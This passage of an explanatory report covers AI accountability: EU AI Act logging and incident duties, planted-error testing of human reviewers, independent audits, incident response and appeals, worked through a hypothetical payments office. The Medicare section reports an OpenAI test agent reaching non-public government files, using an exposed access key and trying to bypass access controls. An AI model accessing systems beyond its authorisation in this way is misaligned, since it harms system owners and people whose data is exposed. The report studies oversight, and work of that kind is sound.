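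### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and major changes, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring during use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can set a different period, and financial institutions keep the logs under their own sector's rules.

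The Act's logging duties, like its oversight duties, apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Companies don't have to comply yet, although Du and Chen describe the duty to keep records as already in force. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that set these dates, exempts systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An older private system could therefore run for years without any duty under the Act to keep logs.

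The Act specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't expressly require a reviewer's name or protection against later changes.

Six months can also be too short. A wrong "hold" in the payments office could last a year, and in England people generally have six years to sue for breach of contract. An office that deletes its logs after six months may destroy the supplier's best evidence before the supplier knows there is a dispute. IAPP notes that most medium-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anybody knows how to retrieve its logs.

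### Technical standards for logging

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, but they are late. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, describes what AI systems should be able to log and how to organise the information. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that it had just reached the final-draft stage. ISO's undated catalogue page, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, lists it as under publication, with final production steps that take up to seven weeks.

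The draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to show companies how to comply with Article 12. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. According to VDE, a German engineering association, it covers how to choose which events to log, what deployers need for their monitoring, and the special rules for biometric identification. It also refers to the international standard. In September 2026, Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still listed it as under development.

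CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that the two European standards bodies can save time by skipping the final vote if the response to a draft is positive. They will then deal with the comments in the next version, so the first version may contain problems that somebody has already reported. After a standard is published, the European Commission will check it against the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that follows the standard can presume that it complies with the law only after the standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. A company that builds a logging system now should expect to revise it.

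### Traceability against privacy

The record of the Ashdown payment contains a supplier's bank details and the number of seconds Osei looked at a page. A similar record in a hospital would contain a patient's illness. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia. The experts called this a paradox because the logging that makes a system accountable may itself be surveillance, and other people with access may use the data for new purposes.

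Osei faces that risk. The office recorded her 48 seconds to find out why errors get through, but Harris could just as easily use such figures to rank reviewers by speed, which would encourage them to check less. A written rule that managers can see individual timings only when investigating an error would help, if the system also logs who looks at them.

Among the remedies that Jenkins and colleagues consider promising are layered audit trails, access that depends on a person's role, and separate retention rules for routine data and evidence. They present these as directions for research, not as tested solutions. For the payments office, they might look like this, with invented periods:

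| Layer | Contents | Who can see it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal | Hashes and roots | The office and its auditor | 10 years |
| Decision | Amount, output, system version, authority, reviewer, reason, effect | Harris, Novak and the auditor; each supplier sees a version of its own records | 7 years |
| Detail | Copies of documents, tool results, pages opened | An investigator who gives a reason, which the system logs | 18 months, or until a dispute ends |

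The office can delete a detailed file without breaking the chain if the chain contains only a hash of that file. But if the file has few possible contents, such as "approved" or "refused", somebody could hash each possibility and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it prevents this, as long as the office deletes that number along with the file. Until then, the hash may still count as personal data.

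Deciding how long to keep the detail is harder. Deleting it early protects Osei and the suppliers from its misuse, but also helps an office that doesn't want to find its mistakes. It would be fairer to start the 18 months when the supplier learns of the decision, not when the office makes it, because otherwise the office could delay telling the supplier until the detail has been deleted.

### Why a log alone makes nobody answerable

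Public descriptions of AI agents contain much more about recording actions than about correcting them. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) checked whether a reader could find certain safeguards in 63 of these descriptions, made up of 46 research papers and 17 other documents such as technical manuals.

| Safeguard | Clearly described | Partly described | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
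|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| A check placed before an action with serious effects | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

The standards were fairly strict. Retrying a failed task didn't count as repair, and a feedback form counted as a clear way to challenge an action only if the document explained who would review the complaint. The one clear example of a way to challenge an action came from general work on AI design, not from a description of a working agent.

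These numbers don't measure how many agents have such safeguards, as Shi and DiFranzo make clear. Companies may have controls that they don't publish, and researchers writing about how agents use software have little reason to describe a complaints procedure. One person did most of the classification, with no independent second estimate, and distinguishing "partly" from "clearly" takes judgement. Still, the gap between 37 and 1 is too large for a few doubtful classifications to explain.

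Shi and DiFranzo argue that a log is only evidence, and that it doesn't make anyone answerable unless somebody can use it to question the organisation and require a correction. Their example is an agent that handles airline bookings. The airline may have a complete trace of every step, while a passenger whose seat the agent cancelled has no notice, no reference number and nobody to ask. A passenger who didn't give the agent its instructions may not even know that an agent was involved.

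They also warn that a good log can make things worse by giving the impression that somebody is in control. An organisation may let an agent act unsupervised because it logs everything the agent does, and then leave the people affected to find and prove any error.

The payments office needs to link the log to the people in its table of owners. It can check whether the records are complete enough by running a drill in which an outsider reconstructs a decision. The next "hold" notice sent to Ashdown should also include the record number, the fact that software recommended the hold, and Novak's name as the person who can explain and lift it. When Ashdown calls, Novak needs to be able to open that record, see what the reviewer saw, and release the money the same day if the hold was wrong.

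## Testing whether the safeguards work

When Ashdown calls about a "hold", Novak can release the money only if the record exists and her control works. The payments office has so far assumed both. It has also assumed that reviewers with nine minutes per request catch 60% of errors. It can't check that figure by counting the errors they report, because nobody knows how many they missed.

A planted error is a known wrong output that a tester places among real ones to measure how often reviewers catch it. The dangerous command in Anthropic's approval study is an example.

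### Fake bombs and old mammograms

Airports test their screeners every day through threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and a screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum catch rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also retrains screeners with low scores, according to *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. The TSA replaces pictures that almost every screener catches, and it checks whether the ones many screeners miss are unrealistically hard.

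Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, used the same idea in a hospital. Over nine months they mixed 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. Each case had a fictitious name, identity number and date of birth, though the year of birth was real. The researchers kept the results out of the official records, and revealed that a case was planted only if a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on it. All 14 had agreed to take part, yet none reported recognising a planted case.

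The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too, but lack of effort is unlikely to explain the higher miss rate in the clinic, because people would probably try harder when the patients seemed real. The result agrees with Wolfe's earlier experiments on rare objects in cluttered images.

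### Planting errors in the payments office

The tester should start with errors that the office has made, copying examples from Novak's complaints, Doyle's reconciliations and the random sample of requests and changing the details. The test cases should include both false invoices that the system recommends paying and valid invoices that it recommends holding. If the tester plants only wrong "pay" recommendations, the office learns nothing about the errors that hurt suppliers.

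The payment software must block every planted request, even if the reviewer approves it, so that the test moves no money. The tester should try this block on a request for a penny first. The software must also send no emails about these requests. The suppliers should be invented so that no real supplier waits for payment, but each needs bank details and a few months of past invoices, or the reviewer will recognize the test from the empty file.

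The tester can hide the planted errors by adding two a day at irregular times and keeping the list of them outside the payments system. The 200 requests selected each day already contain about eight errors, so two more raise the share from 4% to 5%, and planting 50 takes 25 working days. Planting all 50 in one day would raise the share to almost a quarter. Reviewers would notice, and would also catch more errors because errors had become common. They should know that the office plants errors, but not when.

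Once the reviewer has decided, the tester withdraws the request and tells the reviewer it was a test. The office then has to remove the request from payment totals and from any data the provider uses for training. The request should stay in the audit trail, with a later entry marking it as a test, because deleting it would break the chain of hashes.

### How much a catch rate proves

Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of the 50 planted errors. The best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, but another 50 errors would probably give a somewhat different result. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is

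(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number planted and *z* is 1.96. With *p* at 0.6 and *n* at 50, this gives 0.593 ± 0.131, or about 46% to 72%. The assumed 60% could therefore be right, but so could 50% or 70%.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
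| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% |
| 500 | 300 | 56% to 64% |

Each reviewer gets ten of the 50, and a range of 31% to 83% is far too wide for ranking individuals. The office also can't easily detect improvement from one round to the next. If Harris redesigns the review screen and the reviewers then catch 36 of 50, the rate has risen from 60% to 72%, but a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in five even if the new screen had no effect.

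If reviewers catch all 60 errors planted in a test, their true miss rate could still be about 5%, because reviewers who miss 5% of errors have a 4.6% chance of catching all 60 (0.95^60). When reviewers miss none, dividing three by the number of planted errors gives a rough upper limit on their true miss rate.

### Errors that are too easy or look fake

These intervals allow only for chance. They can't correct for planted errors that differ from real ones. Suppose the 50 errors break down like this:

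| Type of planted error | Planted | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped amount | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Wrong bank details | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Breach of a contract term | 10 | 2 | 20% |

If half the office's real errors are breaches of contract terms, 30% are wrong bank details and 20% are mistyped amounts, the reviewers would catch only about 43% of all real errors. The tester could have reported any rate from 20% to 90% by choosing which type to plant. The office should publish the rate for each type and weight the total by its best estimate of the real mix. That estimate will be imperfect because it is based only on errors that somebody eventually found.

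Reviewers may also recognise a planted error as a fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. In some, for example, the object seemed to pass through something else in the bag, and in others the screeners thought no terrorist would put a gun where it appeared, on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of images unrealistic when the threat was on loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag.

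Screeners at that airport caught 88% of all projected threats. If they caught every unrealistic threat, they caught only about 82% of the rest. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the scores probably overstate how often screeners would catch real threats. They still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on projected images also do better in a certification test.

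The payments office can check its fakes with little effort by asking a colleague from another department to classify 20 requests as planted or real, each with an equal chance of being either. Someone who can't tell the difference should classify about ten correctly, and would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. If the colleague does that well, the fakes need to be more convincing.

### Planted errors as practice

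Planting errors can improve detection as well as measure it, though perhaps only for the kinds of error planted. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a rare T or O among similar shapes. They then planted extra targets and pointed out each one after the student had answered. When every planted target was the same letter, students became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. In a later experiment, four-fifths of the planted targets were one letter. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance.

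A tester who planted only mistyped amounts might therefore see reviewers' scores rise every month while they still missed breaches of contract. Reading an invoice is very different from finding a letter on a screen, and Becker and colleagues say it is unclear how far their result extends to complex work. Varying the types of error planted is still a sensible precaution.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people seemed to want more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report the biggest shifts in how much evidence people wanted, which may mean that studies with weaker results went unpublished.

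If invoice reviewers behave similarly, they miss some errors because they approve requests they are unsure about. Pressure to catch more errors would then also lead them to reverse more correct recommendations. Harris therefore needs to know both the catch rate and the rate of wrong reversals, since a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error.

The office should also give feedback selectively, showing reviewers the planted errors they missed but not confirming each routine approval. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned the result of every trial, probably because they were nearly always told that there had been nothing to find.

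Other remedies have mostly failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, and according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen. For the riskiest payments, a second reviewer may be the better safeguard, and planted errors can show whether the pair catches more errors than a single reviewer.

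### Approval rates, times, overrides and appeals

Most offices will prefer to monitor figures they already have, which cost almost nothing to collect.

| Indicator | What it can reveal | How it misleads | How staff can satisfy it without checking better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate: share of requests paid | A reviewer who pays everything | It depends on how many bad invoices arrive | Hold a few good invoices |
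| Time per case | Decisions too fast for anyone to have read the file | A long time may mean a phone call | Leave the page open before clicking |
| Override rate: share of recommendations reversed | A reviewer who never disagrees with the system | It counts wrong reversals as well as right ones, and should fall when the system improves | Reverse small, harmless recommendations |
| Reversals on appeal | Errors that reached suppliers | It leaves out everyone who didn't appeal | Settle complaints informally, or make appealing harder |

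The override rate is the easiest of these to mistake for evidence of independent judgement. If the reviewers catch 60% of the eight errors among the 200 selected requests and wrongly reverse 2% of the 192 correct recommendations, they make about 8.6 reversals a day, an override rate of 4.3%. Reviewers who reversed 4.3% of recommendations at random would have the same rate, but would catch about one error every three days instead of nearly five a day.

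Harris should report both the share of holds that suppliers appeal and the share of appeals they win. Suppose the office wrongly holds 100 invoices, ten suppliers appeal and nine win. That leaves 91 wrong holds in place. If the office then shortens the deadline so that only two suppliers appeal, and both win, reversals fall from nine to two and the office seems to have improved.

The experiment by Beck and colleagues showed that time per case is a weak guide to accuracy, but a three-second approval of a ten-page contract is still a good reason to investigate. Indicators like these are best used to decide where to plant more errors, and they stop being useful for this if reviewers' pay depends on them.

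### The reconstruction drill

The office can hold a reconstruction drill to test whether anybody can explain a decision months later, which planted errors don't test. Without warning, someone from outside the payments team picks a past decision and asks for its record, its owner and the person who could have stopped it. The outsider should draw the request number at random from the full sequence, including closed requests, because staff would pick a tidy case. The decision should be at least three months old so that nobody can rely on memory.

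The office passes if all of these happen within two working days:

- Staff produce the original record, and its hash matches the one lodged with the auditor.
- Using the record alone, the outsider writes down what the system received and recommended, what the reviewer saw and did, and what happened to the money. The bank statement and the supplier's letters don't contradict this account.
- The owner at the time, or a named successor, explains the decision and accepts responsibility for it.
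- The person who could have stopped it stops a test request with their own login, without asking permission.

It is a failure if any one of these is missing, if staff rebuild the record from old emails, or if the answer to "who?" is a team, a shared mailbox or the provider's help desk. The office shouldn't average the results for the parts, because a perfect record of a wrong decision doesn't get a supplier paid if nobody can correct it.

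Suppose the outsider draws a February request that the system held and then closed after 30 days. Novak finds the record within an hour, and it shows the recommendation, the evidence and the reviewer's reason. She can explain the hold, but nobody can explain the closure, because the 30-day setting came with the software. The drill fails even though the log is complete. The office has learned, before a supplier had to find out, that nobody is responsible for the setting.

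A small number of drills also provides limited evidence, because an office that passes ten in a row could still fail about a quarter of drills in the long run.

### Who should run the tests

Staff inside the office know what a convincing false invoice looks like, but they may also want their colleagues to do well. The TSA found signs of this in its covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a banned item through a checkpoint. Local staff usually ran the tests, but when a contractor repeated them at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse, by an amount that is classified. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, since some airports struggled to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap later narrowed, which officials attributed to better communication with the airports.

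Outsiders are not always stricter than an agency's own staff, though. GAO reports that pass rates on the TSA's yearly certification exam dipped in 2010, when agency staff took over marking from a contractor. Officials said this was because the new examiners had been less flexible.

Illinois Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to have outside audits if their revenue exceeded $500 million the year before, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits are annual, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports. The state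 attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, but private citizens can't sue, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

The audit covers whether a developer complies with the law, which mostly deals with preventing and reporting catastrophic risks. A developer could pass without anyone measuring how many errors its reviewers catch, and the law doesn't cover a business like the payments office.

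SB 315 also leaves auditors partly dependent on the companies they examine. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that the developer itself must hire the auditor each year. Conflict-of-interest rules can exclude an auditor with other ties to the developer, but an auditor without such ties still has a reason to avoid upsetting a client it hopes to keep.

California's Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, where people could report their misconduct. A dishonest auditor would then have more to lose. But a register doesn't change who pays auditors or require developers to hire them. As of July 2026, neither California's frontier AI law nor New York's required an independent audit.

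An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can make their reports more truthful. Industrial plants there hired private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues found that these auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of payment alone mattered.

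The payments office can copy most of this arrangement. Someone above Harris, such as the finance director, should choose the outside auditor and agree a fixed fee for several years, so that the auditor doesn't lose next year's work over a bad result. Staff who know the invoices can write the planted errors. The auditor decides which errors to use and when, keeps the list, and draws the cases for the drills. A second firm can occasionally repeat a few tests.

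The results should go straight to the finance director and show how many errors were planted and how many were caught. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of American airports reported no threat image projection results, partly because the TSA had switched the system off on some new X-ray machines. The agency had no process for checking that every airport had reported. If nobody plants any errors in a month, that month should therefore count as a failed test, not as a month without misses.

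## Responding when an error is found

Suppliers may have waited weeks for their money by the time the payments office finds a real error, whereas planted errors harm nobody because the tester withdraws them. Suppose a software update makes the system hold four valid invoices a day, and the reviewers don't reverse the holds. After 25 working days, the office has wrongly withheld payment from 100 suppliers. When one of them complains, Novak opens the record and sees that the purchase-order search failed. These figures are invented, but responding to an error in any automated output takes much the same work.

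| Step | Who acts in the payments office | What delay costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or limit the output | Novak, who owns the "hold" recommendation | Four more wrong refusals a day |
| Preserve the records | The person who runs the log | Routine deletion or a hasty repair destroys the evidence |
| Find everyone affected | Doyle, who did not make the decisions | Suppliers who never complain stay unpaid |
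| Notify them and any authority | Novak writes to suppliers, the finance director to authorities | Suppliers cannot protect themselves, and legal deadlines pass |
| Correct the decisions | Reviewers who did not handle the original requests | Suppliers go on waiting for money the office owes |
| Compensate | The finance director | Suppliers' overdraft and late-payment charges grow |
| Change the cause | Harris, with the software provider | The same error returns |

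The steps can overlap. Novak can warn suppliers while Doyle is still counting them, and the office can pay the first few before it has found the rest.

Novak can stop the error without switching off the whole system by suspending every "hold" that follows a failed search and sending those requests to a reviewer, while the fraud checks keep running. Before anyone repairs the search, the person who runs the log should copy the affected records, the software version and the instructions, and suspend automatic deletion. Otherwise the repair may remove the evidence that the fault existed.

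### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an unreleased model on research questions. During a task about public spending on medicines in Australia, an AI agent running on the model reached non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor.

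The response is better documented than most because a senator's request led the government to release almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). They are in Australian time, so the access on 18 June, US time, appears as 19 June. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare.

| Date in 2026 | Who could detect the problem | Who had to tell somebody | Who could repair it |
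|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June: the agent gains access | OpenAI, which ran the agent, and Services Australia, which ran the portal | Nobody, since neither had noticed | Services Australia, which did not know of the weakness |
| By 12 August: OpenAI records the incident | OpenAI had found it, but Services Australia had not | OpenAI | OpenAI for its own testing, Services Australia for the portal |
| 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia | Services Australia, once it read the email | Services Australia, to the rest of the government | Services Australia, once it read the email |
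| 15 September: Services Australia confirms the weakness | Services Australia, looking for any further damage | Services Australia, to the rest of the government | Services Australia, which had begun strengthening the portal |
| 24 September: the government tells the public | Government investigators, checking other systems | The government and OpenAI, as facts emerged | Services Australia and its minister |

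No published inquiry has assigned these duties, so the last three columns are based on who had the knowledge and power to act. The government commissioned a rapid review and released its 18 recommendations, but not the full report.

The prime minister's office learned of the incident 92 days after the access. For about the first 54 days, neither OpenAI nor Services Australia had noticed anything. For the next 29, OpenAI had recorded the incident but had not told Services Australia. After OpenAI's email, the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

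The longest delay was therefore in detection, and it ended because someone else was vigilant. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI began reviewing its earlier training and testing after a July incident that affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without that incident, perhaps nobody would have looked for the one in June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed the access.

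The 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking before raising an alarm is reasonable, but only Services Australia could fix the weakness in its portal, and other people might have found it in the meantime. Evidence can also disappear during a delay. If a portal kept its access logs for 60 days, it would have deleted those from 19 June on 18 August, six days after OpenAI recorded the incident.

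Despite the delay, the notice was still inaccurate. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or similar keys). At the end of the month, OpenAI published a statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), apologising for its handling of the response. IT-Online's summary of that statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, or may have meant different kinds of credentials, but in either case Services Australia needed a correction.

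The account of who else was affected also changed. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that on 24 September Marles described the agents' activity on three other government websites as apparently "entirely normal". Four days later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a reporting system in the state of Victoria, and had tried unsuccessfully to bypass access controls at a national health institute. It was unclear how much of the Victorian information should have been public. An organisation that tells people they are unaffected should therefore give the date of its evidence and promise to write again if the evidence changes.

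OpenAI sent its notice to an address where the public reports security problems. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and took almost 36 hours to notice the email. The agency is responsible for that delay, but OpenAI was reporting its own intrusion and could have telephoned the agency's head of security and asked for confirmation. In the payments office, Novak likewise should not assume a supplier has read a notice just because she sent it.

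At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. OpenAI promised immediate notice and regular updates in future, and was extending its review of agent testing back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

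Nobody has faced charges over the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes the Australian Federal Police as saying in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation. The government's taskforce was supposed to consider whether anyone had broken the law. If every agency that knows of an incident waits for another to report it, the police may never investigate.

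### Establishing responsibility for the Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face detected the July incident itself and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI disclosed the following week that its own models were responsible, according to Clearwater Security (2026). Hugging Face could examine its own systems, but the public learned from OpenAI who had run the agents.

OpenAI published a technical report in August, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, and reported how many had taken part. It was less certain about their purpose and described only what seemed to have been the main motive. Evidence about agents' behaviour also can't show which people at OpenAI should have prevented the incident, or whether they were negligent. Answering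 those questions requires evidence about what staff knew and decided, and somebody with the authority to judge it.

Outsiders can usually examine such records only if the company cooperates or the law compels it to. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a more permanent arrangement proposed by Australia's parliamentary committee on AI, in which independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to AI companies' systems and activities. The evaluators could examine the evidence before the company decides what to disclose.

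### Legal duties to report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

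The system's provider must report to the authorities in the country where the incident happened. It must do so as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must also investigate without delay, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later search for the cause. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

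Providers don't yet have to report incidents under Article 73. The duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it starts in December 2027 at the earliest, like the Act's oversight and logging duties. Article 55 already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. If an error exposes personal data, the GDPR generally gives organisations 72 hours to report the breach to the data protection authority, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

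Even when Article 73 takes effect, it would probably not cover an incident like the Medicare one, which involved an unreleased model and no serious harm. Its 15-day deadline also starts only when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI's 29 days of silence would have exceeded such a limit, but the 54 days before it noticed anything would not have counted. A reporting deadline is therefore effective only if someone also has a duty to look for incidents.

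On 10 November the Australian government announced a new AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly, and it intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. The reporting deadline is unclear, but companies that meet it can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The parliamentary committee likewise recommended that regulators should not use information from compulsory reports to impose penalties, though they could still investigate independently. The reasoning is the same as for protecting American pilots who report their mistakes. Such protection makes sense as long as it covers only the report and doesn't excuse the original conduct.

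Britain has no general duty to report AI incidents. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons on 18 November 2026, covers incident reporting and redress. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee listed the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses among ten critical weaknesses.

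### The right to contest a decision

Reporting duties alert authorities to an error, and data protection law lets the person affected challenge the decision. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, which has applied since 2018, covers significant decisions made about a person solely by automated means. If the decision is based on a contract or the person's consent, the organisation must let the person contest it, state their view and have a human intervene. If a specific law authorises the decision instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people can also demand an understandable explanation of how an organisation used their data, and that handing over a formula is not enough.

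In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 broadened the right to contest significant, solely automated decisions. The right now applies whatever the legal basis for the decision, with limited exceptions (UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D).

Neither law helps people who don't realise they have something to contest. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has warned that people may not know when AI influenced a decision about them, according to *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026). A decision with meaningful human involvement also falls outside these rights, even if the reviewer relied on a wrong recommendation. The Committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists the lack of an effective remedy among the problems with existing protections.

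The right to contest a decision also covers only a person's own case. If a sole trader wins, Article 22 doesn't expressly require the payments office to check whether it treated 99 others the same way. The GDPR's separate duty to keep personal data accurate might require that in some cases, but an office that waits for a court to decide will leave people unpaid for years.

### Why appeals miss most errors

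Suppose five of the 100 wrongly refused suppliers appeal and four win. That leaves 96 errors uncorrected, because one supplier lost its appeal and 95 never appealed, even though the 80% success rate suggests a fair and effective process.

If *N* is the number of wrong refusals, *a* the share of those suppliers who appeal and *w* the share of their appeals that succeed, the number of errors left is

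*N* × (1 − *a* × *w*) = 100 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.8) = 96.

The office can improve either share, or stop relying on appeals:

| Change | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 96 |
| Every justified appeal succeeds | 5 | 95 |
| Twice as many suppliers appeal | 8 | 92 |
| Half of the suppliers appeal | 40 | 60 |
| The office reopens the other 96 cases and corrects 90% of them | About 90 | About 10 |

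Making appeals fairer is worthwhile for the people who use them, but here it corrects only one more error. Free appeals and clearer notices might help more people, though most of the errors would remain uncorrected even if half of the suppliers appealed.

Appeals are an equally poor way to estimate the number of errors. Suppose the office refused 500 requests in those 25 days, 100 of them wrongly. Harris could truthfully report that appeals had overturned only four of the 500 refusals, or 0.8%, although the real error rate was 20%. She can't correct the figure by assuming that people who appeal are typical, because those with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

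A random sample gives a better estimate. Suppose Doyle draws 50 of the 495 refusals that nobody appealed and finds that ten were wrong. That suggests about 99 wrong refusals among the 495, with a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 56 to 164. Even the lower end of that wide range is 14 times the four errors that the appeals revealed.

A successful appeal still helps the office investigate, because the supplier has already done some of the work and the record may show a fault that affected others.

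### When to reopen cases unasked

An institution should reopen similar cases as soon as one proven error reveals a cause that they share, such as a faulty rule, a software version or a bad source of data. Novak's record shows a failed purchase-order search, so Doyle can search the audit trail for every "hold" that followed the same failure. Robodebt's averaging and Horizon's false shortfalls both had causes that affected far more people than those who challenged them.

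If the cause is unknown, the office can use the sample to decide whether to reopen refusals. Reopening is worthwhile when the chance that a refusal was wrong, multiplied by the harm, exceeds the cost of checking. If a wrong refusal costs a supplier 400 and a check costs 30, the threshold is 30/400, or 7.5%. In Doyle's sample, 20% of refusals were wrong, and the lower end of the interval is about 11%, so the office should reopen all 495. At nine minutes each, this would take the five reviewers about two and a half days. The calculation must include the supplier's loss, because an office that counts only its own money will never reopen a refusal that saved it 400.

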